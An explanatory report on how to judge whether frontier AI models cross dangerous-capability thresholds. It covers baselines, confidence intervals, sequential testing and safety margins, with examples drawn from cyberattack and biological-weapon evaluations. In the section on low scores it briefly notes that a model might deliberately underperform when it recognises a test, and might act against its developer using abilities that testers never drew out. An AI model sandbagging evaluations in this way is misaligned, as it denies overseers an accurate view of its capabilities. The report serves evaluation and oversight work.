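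The same reasoning applies to harm. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year without AI, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that advanced models open to the public would add about $68 billion. Their result is proportional to the baseline, so the added harm would fall to their $1 billion reference level only if the baseline were below $7.4 billion. Even the losses reported to the FBI in 2024, $16.6 billion, are more than twice that.

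This makes the conclusion robust to errors in the baseline, but not to errors elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures for the number and success of AI-assisted attacks as illustrative. They also assume AI doesn't help defenders, although they acknowledge it probably does. If these assumptions made the added harm 70 times too high, the true figure would be below $1 billion even with the original baseline.

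### Substitutes for a control arm

A developer who needs to know more than a limit on the gain must find another comparison for the assisted arm. Each substitute relies on an assumption that a randomised control arm would make unnecessary.

| Substitute | What the tester has to assume |
|---|---|
| A fixed level | Danger begins at that level, whatever people could do before |
| Tools from an earlier year | The tester can recreate the tools and find people who work as they did then |
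| The previous model | The verdict on that model was right, and the comparison covers the skills that matter |
| Control arms from past trials | People, tasks and conditions are the same, and unaided success hasn't changed |
| Experts' estimates | The true baseline is within the experts' range |

Testing a model against a fixed level is the simplest option and the only one that doesn't require estimating what people could do without the model. By itself, though, it suits only thresholds that involve no comparison, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks.

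OpenAI's threshold for novices and known biological threats uses a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The definition is clear, but evaluators cannot easily give participants the internet of 2021. The control arm in Cambridge had the internet of 2025 with AI sites blocked, which is probably the closest practical equivalent. That still adds four years of tutorials and scientific papers, and some text written by AI. Participants may also have learned to study or search differently from using chatbots at home. If these changes help people, a trial today understates the gain over 2021, and the error grows each year.

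Comparing a model with its predecessor is much quicker. Anthropic took this approach in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It ran no trials with human participants because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, which it had already assessed. On automated biology tests, however, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. For example, it scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 56% for Mythos 5.

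Anthropic's evidence that Opus 5 was weaker came partly from a harmless protein-design project that each model had to plan and carry out in 24 hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 requested designs. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice with different settings. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after dropping part of the goal, and the other produced none because the model got stuck checking its own work. The result is relevant because a long project resembles expert work more closely than a quiz does. But three attempts are too few to show how often either model would fail, and a later version of Opus 5 might not get stuck.

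Any mistake in the verdict on Mythos 5 also carries over to the verdict on Opus 5. Anthropic had at least tested Mythos 5 with people, so the verdict on Opus 5 was only one comparison away from a trial. If a developer clears each new model because it resembles the previous one, small differences can add up unnoticed. If each comparison can miss an increase of three percentage points, five in a row can miss a total increase of 15 points. A developer could prevent this by always comparing new models with the last one it tested with people, even if that model is no longer the latest.

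### Borrowing a control arm from the past

Medical researchers have long had to do without a control arm in some trials, for instance when a disease is rare or patients refuse to join a trial in which they might not get the new drug. In a single-arm trial, every patient receives the drug, and researchers rely on other evidence about how patients do without it. *Threshold‐crossing* (Eichler, Bloechl‐Daum and colleagues, 2016) proposes a stricter procedure for such trials.

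The researchers first define the patients, the outcome and the measure of the drug's effect. They use past trials or medical records to estimate how similar patients do without the drug. Before enrolling anyone, they set an efficacy threshold above that estimate and agree it with regulators. If the result is above the threshold, they conclude that the drug works, and if it is below a second, lower threshold, they stop developing it. If the result is between the two, they run a randomised trial or, where that is impractical, another single-arm trial.

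The fixed order is meant to stop researchers from making the drug look good by picking past patients who did unusually badly. An AI developer might instead be tempted to pick past participants who did unusually well without a model, so that its own model seems to add little. Agreeing on the comparison group before the trial would prevent this too.

Using past data in place of a control group can greatly reduce the number of participants a trial needs. In one of Eichler and colleagues' simulations, a randomised trial needs about 800 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations. A single-arm trial would need only about 200 if the researchers knew the untreated average exactly. If they estimated that average from the records of about 1,000 past patients, and set the threshold at the top of its 95% confidence interval, the trial would need about 400.

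Suppose a team repeats the Cambridge exercises with a newer model and no control arm. Five of the 76 people in the original control arm completed the core sequence, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the unaided success rate is 13.3%. If the team uses this as its threshold, 16 of 77 people with the new model (21%) would have to succeed for it to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate with the model was above 13.3%. The new participants would need the same laboratory, time limits and rules for dropouts, since a difference in any of these could change the success rate by several percentage points.

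Even then, the comparison fails if the rate of unaided success has changed since the records were made. Eichler and colleagues show that a useless drug can cross the threshold if untreated patients now do better than those in the records, and they suggest setting the threshold higher. This is cautious in medicine, where a false positive puts a useless drug on the market. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a higher threshold makes it more likely that a dangerous model goes without safeguards, so a developer may prefer to accept more false alarms.

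Eichler and colleagues intend their method for efficacy and doubt that it would work for safety, because usually no single variable measures whether a drug is safe. This objection has less force for a trial like the one in Cambridge, which has a safety purpose but measures whether a model works as an aid to a particular task. A single success rate can express that.

They also describe "parachute cases", in which the outcomes with and without a treatment are so well understood and so different that chance or bias can't reasonably explain the difference. Few people would insist on a new control arm if 60% of novices completed the core sequence with a new model, but they should insist on one if 15% did.

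### Asking experts for a range

Testers who have no past control arm can ask specialists to estimate the baseline. Anterola and colleagues consider such estimates a central source of evidence on biological attacks. They recommend dividing the path to an attack into stages, collecting a range of estimates for each, and combining them in a simulation to get an overall success rate. They found no published exercise of this kind in biology that covers the whole path, compares the result with an explicit baseline, and is accepted by several companies.

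Dividing the path into stages makes the experts' reasoning easier to examine, but it can multiply their errors. If an attack has six stages and the experts overestimate the chance of success at each by 50%, the overall estimate will be about 11 times too high (1.5⁶). When the same bias affects the estimates with and without the model, some of it cancels in the ratio of the two estimates but not in their difference.

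The Cambridge trial offers a rare check on such estimates. Experts and forecasters expected 12% of the control arm to finish the core sequence, and 6.6% did. They were off by a factor of nearly two on a concrete task in a known laboratory, and estimates for a secret attack are unlikely to be better. An error of that size may not matter in a break-even analysis. If 60% succeed with a model, the baseline would have to reach 40% to change the conclusion, and both 6.6% and 12% are far below that. But if 25% succeed, a baseline above 5% would change the conclusion, and the experts' estimates are of little use.

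### Before AI or after it?

With any of these substitutes, evaluators still have to choose between a pre-AI baseline and a post-AI one, which includes the models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that with a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

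GovAI found that some developers' policies already let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the question of whether the baseline should include the company's own existing models. If it does, a company's earlier releases make its later ones look harmless. The baseline might even include models that competitors are expected to release, in which case each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

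A post-AI baseline fits the choice a company faces over a single release, since withholding one more model may not prevent any attacks if equally good models are already on the market. But a government, or the companies together, can't use it to measure how much risk AI has added.

Publishing the success rate with each model would let outsiders keep track of both. In the earlier example, six releases each add eight points and raise novices' success from 5% to 53%. If the developers test on the same task and publish the levels, anyone can see the rate climb from 13% with the first release to 53% with the sixth, which crosses a 50% threshold. If they publish only the gains, readers have to add them up, and the errors accumulate. If each gain has a standard error of four points and the trials are independent, the total of 48 points has a standard error of nearly ten.

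*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about what contributes to the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last is the hardest to follow because no single company controls the combined risk.

### When the model acts alone

When a model attacks a computer network by itself, there is no unaided user to compare it with, but human attackers still provide a baseline of a kind. Comparing the model's success rate with theirs can be misleading. Suppose people make 100 attempts a year and succeed in 60% of them, and a model with the same success rate makes 1,000 more. The overall rate stays at 60%, but successful attacks rise from 60 to 660 a year. Anterola and colleagues note that once models operate at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend more on what the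 models can do than on how many attackers there are.

Testers therefore usually set the model a fixed task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) uses a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. With so few attempts, the difference between six and two could be due to chance, though the difference between six and none is unlikely to be.

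Completing the whole attack is a demanding criterion, so a model that fails may still be close to succeeding. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 98.4% of them to complete the attack 60% of the time, and at 95.1% to complete it 20% of the time. A model that fails all ten of its attempts could still have a true completion rate of up to 26%, which corresponds to a success rate of nearly 96% per step. Testers who want to know whether a model is approaching a threshold should therefore also count the steps it completes.

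Every attempt in the simulation starts from the same point of access, so the test doesn't show whether a model could get into a network in the first place. Anterola and colleagues call the simulation the best available public proxy for this kind of capability, but they don't treat its results as the success rate of real attacks.

They propose a common minimum threshold that any model reaches if it completes the attack at all within a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have reached it. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A shared threshold would have made the two decisions easier to compare.

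Under the proposed rule, however, the verdict depends on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would reach the threshold in about 40% of tests with ten attempts and 92% of tests with 50. A developer could improve its chance of staying below the threshold by making fewer attempts, so the rule should specify how many are required.

### Human time as a scale

METR measures models that act alone by their time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so human performance provides the scale and not a control arm. The tester needs to know how long each task takes people who can do it, but not how many people can.

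The scale works only within the range of difficulty its tasks cover. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it put Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. Anterola and colleagues decided against using time horizons to track the pace of AI progress because only a few of the tasks are still too hard for frontier models.

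This ceiling effect matters less for certification than for measuring progress. A result of "at least 16 hours" shows that a model has reached an eight-hour threshold. But if two successive models both score "at least 16 hours", nobody can tell whether the second is slightly better or twice as good.

### A past trend as the baseline

Thresholds for AI research often concern the speed of progress, so they need an estimate of how fast progress would otherwise have been. Developers base this estimate on past progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement requires a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. Anthropic's threshold requires progress at twice the pace expected without significant contributions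 from AI.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common test based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a company's model has score Cₙ at time tₙ, and an earlier one has score Cₙ₋ₖ at time tₙ₋ₖ, the rate of progress is

r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ)

The company reaches the threshold if this rate is at least five times its past trend, r₀, over at least three months.

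They try this on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. The score rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. They base the past trend on two earlier Claude models, between which the score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well short of five.

The trend comes from only two models, and the researchers read the scores off a chart. If each of the four scores were wrong by one point, the ratio could be from 2.1 to 3.4. This wouldn't change the verdict under a fivefold threshold, but it shows how much a trend can depend on a few data points. A longer period would give a steadier estimate. If progress had already accelerated by 2024, a longer period would also make recent progress look faster by comparison.

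The developer has to keep its chosen period fixed. Otherwise the boiling frog problem recurs, with a rate of progress in place of a success rate. If the developer updates the trend with each new model, steady acceleration raises the baseline along with the result, and progress could become many times faster without ever crossing the threshold.

A fivefold threshold is also quite lenient. Anterola and colleagues show that progress at five times the trend for three months and progress at twice the trend for a year both produce 12 extra months of progress. But a company that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain 36 extra months without crossing the fivefold threshold. At Mythos Preview's rate, a company would gain 12 extra months in just over seven months. The threshold is lenient because the researchers intend it as a minimum that every company could accept, but it still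 isn't a good warning.

The 2.66-fold rate would exceed Anthropic's twofold threshold on speed alone, but Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly explain much of the acceleration. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, the company said it had not observed a sustained doubling attributable to AI. The disagreement between the two tests is therefore partly about causes. A company may progress faster because it bought more computing power or hired more people, and comparison with a past trend can't separate these effects from the work of its models.

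Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power rose at the same time, and whether models improved especially fast on tests of AI research. They also argue that unusually fast progress may justify more safeguards whatever caused it, because the risks from weapons and cyberattacks grow with it. A developer that accepts this argument can treat the speed of progress as a level, and does not need to know how fast progress would have been without AI.

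## When does a result justify ruling a threshold in or out?

A trial or benchmark gives an estimate, and the true figure may be higher or lower. To rule a threshold in or out, a tester has to show with stated confidence that the model has or hasn't reached it. Many results show neither, and the developer must then decide about safeguards without knowing whether the model has reached the threshold.

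### Why "no significant gain" can't rule out a dangerous one

Researchers usually test the hypothesis that the model makes no difference, and report a significant gain if the results would be very unlikely were that hypothesis true. A non-significant result therefore means only that the data are compatible with no gain. The data may be just as compatible with a dangerous gain, especially if the trial was small.

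In the Cambridge trial, for example, Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completing the core sequence, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was a gain of 6.9 percentage points. A developer can therefore rule out a threshold of a 10-point gain for novices like these, but not a threshold of a 5-point gain.

To rule out a gain of d points, the tester has to start from the hypothesis that the gain is at least d and reject it. In practice, the upper end of the confidence interval must be below d. Medical researchers do much the same in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an established one. They decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable, and the new drug fails unless the data rule out a larger deficit.

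The starting hypothesis also determines whether a developer can benefit from a weak trial. If a threshold counts as not reached until someone proves otherwise, a developer can clear almost any model by testing five people per arm. Developers design or pay for many of these trials, and they have a much better incentive if the threshold counts as reached until someone disproves it, because a trial that small would then not clear any model.

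Ruling out a threshold also requires larger trials. If 5% of people succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 75 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points, and about 300 per arm to rule out a gain of 5 points.

### Above, below or undecided

A tester can turn this into a rule with three outcomes. The tester rules the threshold in if the whole confidence interval is above it, rules it out if the whole interval is below it, and leaves the question undecided if the interval includes it. The rule works for a gain or a level, provided the tester fixes the threshold and the confidence level beforehand.

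In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes a result that this rule would classify differently. The model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic would take a success rate below 20% as evidence that the model couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials (13%), which Anthropic called "below our threshold but close to it".

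The 95% confidence interval for 4 successes in 30 runs from about 4% to 31%. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would do this badly about one time in four. With an error rate of 5% in each direction, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Successes in 30 trials | Verdict on a 20% threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Below |
| 3 to 10 | Undecided |
| 11 or more | Above |

Any observed rate between 10% and 33% is therefore undecided. With 300 trials, the undecided range would shrink to roughly 16% to 24%.

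The model's results on 42 harder software problems better support Anthropic's overall conclusion that it fell short in AI research. It solved 23% of them on average, below the required 50%. Even allowing for the small number of problems, the upper end of the uncertainty interval is below 40%.

### When every attempt fails

The arithmetic is simplest if the model never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, it will fail n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

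p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 trials, this upper bound is close to 3/n. The table shows how many trials it takes to bring the bound below a given rate, and how many more it takes if the model succeeds once.

| Upper bound below | Trials needed with no success | Trials needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |

To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials that all fail. Running that many trials may be practical if a model works alone on short tasks, but it is hardly feasible with human participants.

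The trials also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at one task are not. Suppose a model always succeeds at 10% of the tasks in a domain and always fails the rest. If the tester picks one task at random and runs it 59 times, there is a 90% chance that all 59 attempts fail. The tester would then calculate from the formula that the success rate is below 5%, when it is 10% across the domain. If the tester had run 59 different tasks once each, the chance of no successes would have been 0.2%.

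To account for attackers who can retry, a tester might allow five attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. All the attempts at a task then count as one trial. Anthropic's 30 trials with the duplicate-removal program were all at one task, so they are even weaker evidence about software engineering in general than the interval from 4% to 31% suggests.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

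Testers don't have to fix the number of trials in advance. Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked on quality control for the American military during the Second World War, devised a test that lets them assess the evidence after every trial.

The tester chooses two success rates, for instance 5% as acceptable and 20% as dangerous, and tracks how much better the second rate explains the results than the first. This likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Let α be the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of missing a dangerous model. The tester stops when the ratio reaches one of two limits:

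Rule in if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α

Rule out if the ratio is at most β/(1 − α)

With α and β both at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Eighteen failures in a row rule the threshold out, and three successes in the first ten trials rule it in. A single success offsets about eight failures. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 50 to achieve the same error rates. Wald's test needs roughly 30 trials on average if the true success rate is 5%, and fewer than 25 if it is 20%.

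The saving is valid only if the stopping rule is planned in advance. A developer who keeps testing until it sees 14 failures in a row will eventually see them, even if the model succeeds 20% of the time. The method is also better suited to testing a model that works alone than to a trial like the one in Cambridge, where everyone took part at once.

Wald's limits can also reflect that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. If the tester accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm but only a 1% chance of a miss, the limits become about 5 and 1/80. The tester then needs 26 failures in a row, instead of 18, to rule the threshold out, while two successes in the first eight trials are enough to rule it in.

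The same reasoning applies to the decision about safeguards. Let q be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, M the cost of leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and S the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Safeguards are worthwhile if q × M is greater than (1 − q) × S, which means

q > S / (S + M)

If failing to detect that a model has reached the threshold would be 99 times as bad as applying unnecessary safeguards, a developer should apply them whenever it sees more than a 1% chance that the model has reached it. It can therefore be right to apply safeguards to a model that is probably below the threshold. The probability needed to justify safeguards rises as they become more burdensome. If a missed detection would be only four times as bad, the developer should wait until the probability is above 20%.

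### A low score may reflect the test

Confidence intervals account for chance variation, but not for poor elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that success on an evaluation shows a model has a capability, while failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A measured capability is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

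On one cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Another team built better supporting software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A reasonable margin of error around the original 5% would not have included 71%.

A model might also deliberately underperform if it recognises that it is being tested. Further training on the tested tasks may bring out the hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires people to provide good examples. People can't provide these for abilities that no human has.

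Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. This is probably right if it means everything the model could ever do, but ruling out a misuse threshold requires less. As they acknowledge, a tester concerned with misuse needs to find only whatever attackers could find. Testers have some advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. They lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and they may never have had them over a well-funded state. A claim to have ruled out misuse should therefore specify which attackers it covers.

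A model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out.

### How much room to leave

Developers can allow for missed capabilities by requiring a result well below the threshold. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied to Claude Opus 4 let Anthropic release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

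Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about how far that should be. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect, and rate a model by the highest level at which it passes. In their model the rating can be too low but never too high, and the likely shortfall depends on how sensitive the tests are. Suppose the developer sets an alarm at level a, the model's true level is y, and the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level. The chance that the alarm has not gone off is then

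P(no alarm) = e^(−k(y − a))

When a model has only just reached the alarm level, y equals a, so the probability that the tests miss it is 1. If the sensitivity k is 0.5, the rating is on average about two units too low. For a 95% chance that the alarm goes off by the time a model reaches the real threshold, the developer must set the alarm six units below that threshold. Tests that are twice as sensitive would halve this margin to three units. Bova and colleagues admit that the sensitivity of real tests is usually hard to measure, so the formula is more useful for seeing why better elicitation allows a smaller margin than for calculating the margin.

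Developers also need a margin, often called a safety buffer, for the progress models make between rounds of testing. They look for weaker "precursor" abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or both may appear at once, for example because a new elicitation method improves them together.

A jump from 5% to 71% would have exceeded any margin that a developer is likely to accept. Margins are still useful, but their size should depend on evidence about elicitation. A margin of 10 points is too small if a tester's last improvement to the prompts and tools raised the score by 30 points, but it may be enough if several serious attempts to improve them have barely raised the score.

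### The Claude Opus 4 trial

In May 2025 Anthropic had to interpret a result close to its limit. Its trial compared groups of 8 to 10 people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Few developers ran such trials at the time. In a comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation, listed one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

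| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to the limit to rule the threshold out.

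The uncertainty of the ratio supports that conclusion, though its size depends on what the figures after the ± mean, which Anthropic doesn't explain in its account of the trial. If m₁ and m₀ are the two average scores and s₁ and s₀ are their standard errors, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√[(s₁/m₁)² + (s₀/m₀)²]

With nine people per group, the three usual meanings of ± give these 95% confidence intervals:

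| Meaning of ± | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The last meaning is unlikely. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39 points. If scores run from 0% to 100% and average 25%, the standard deviation can be that large only if nearly everyone scores close to zero or close to full marks.

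For Opus 4, the interval includes a ratio of 2.8 whichever way ± is read, so the result is undecided. For Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with its ordinary safeguards, the result depends on what ± means. The trial rules out 2.8 if ± is a standard deviation, but narrowly fails to if ± is a 95% confidence interval. The trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic had other evidence, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet in long conversations with experts.

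The limits of 2.8 and 5 are harder to assess because Anthropic attributes them to its "threat analysis" but doesn't show how it derived them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the internet group's 25% would be 125%. If 100% is the highest possible score, the ratio could not exceed 4, and the trial could not have ruled the threshold in.

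The report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests an explanation. Anthropic says there that the two limits refer to a "real-world" trial, and that it adopted similar ones for written plans to be cautious. Unaided people would probably do much worse in a real laboratory than on paper, so a fivefold gain could be possible in the laboratory. The limit of 2.8 may well be cautious for a written test, as Anthropic says, but the limit of 5 makes little sense for one.

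For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also registered a test of the level. An average score of 80% with the model would indicate the dangerous capability, and a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Opus 4's 63% is between the two, so this test would not have settled the question either.

Everyone in the Opus 4 trial made at least one critical error, but some people using the model might still be able to write a plan without one. The upper bound on their share is 26% if ten people in the trial used the model, and 31% if eight did.

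Anthropic's automated tests were also inconclusive. On two long virology tasks that Opus 4 performed alone, a score below 50% counted towards ruling the threshold out, one above 80% towards ruling it in, and a score in between meant further evaluation was needed. The model scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, taking the best of five attempts.

### Acting on an undecided result

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it, as Anthropic explained when it released Opus 4. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe enough for ordinary safeguards before relying on them. It applied the stronger set, called ASL-3, to Opus 4 without deciding whether the model needed it, but it did rule out the need for the next set, ASL-4.

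The ASL-3 safeguards included filters to block weapons-related requests, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Anthropic reported that the filters needed moderate extra computing power and might occasionally block legitimate requests. These drawbacks are minor compared with the harm from a biological attack, so precaution was reasonable even if the model was probably below the threshold. The company had begun preparing the safeguards before it knew the results, and said it might remove them if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

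Further tests did not resolve the question for later models. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it revised its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most quick tests, but these results did not establish whether the risk was low or high, and laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were available.

Precaution had worked inside Anthropic, but the company found it much less useful for persuading anyone else. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would provide evidence to urge governments and competitors to act, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for that. The company also expected later safeguards to cost far more than ASL-3, and thought some might be impossible without help from others. The case for acting on a small probability is much weaker for those safeguards, because S in the formula is no longer small. At those later levels,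 where the possible harm is also greater, the burden of proof may therefore shift back towards showing that the danger is real.

One proposed remedy is to add warning levels below the main thresholds. To argue that a model has reached a main threshold, a tester needs evidence about nearly the whole process of building a weapon, which nobody can ethically test from start to finish. A single missing step is enough to argue that the model hasn't reached the threshold. The warning levels would instead depend on things a developer can measure, such as how much faster people finish a harmless task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level.

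Adding earlier levels would make precaution more predictable, since developers now often decide on it case by case. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic introduced protective measures against novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5 although it had concluded that the model did not reach CB-2. Every new level needs its own cut score, and results can be inconclusive there too, but a mistake at an early level matters less because the response can be modest.

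Ruling out a threshold can still depend heavily on judgement, as it did in September 2026 when Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed with the decision but not with how Anthropic had reached it. They noted that it relied heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. If three experts had each run one independent trial and all three trials had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would still be 63%.

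The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation. On a biological sequence-design test, people could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to give the model a larger budget or show how its score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not reached the model's limit.

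Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers wanted an independent assessor to see all the unpublished evidence and publish a conclusion. This would be particularly useful when a result is undecided, because a developer that has to prove its model is below a threshold currently also judges whether it has succeeded.
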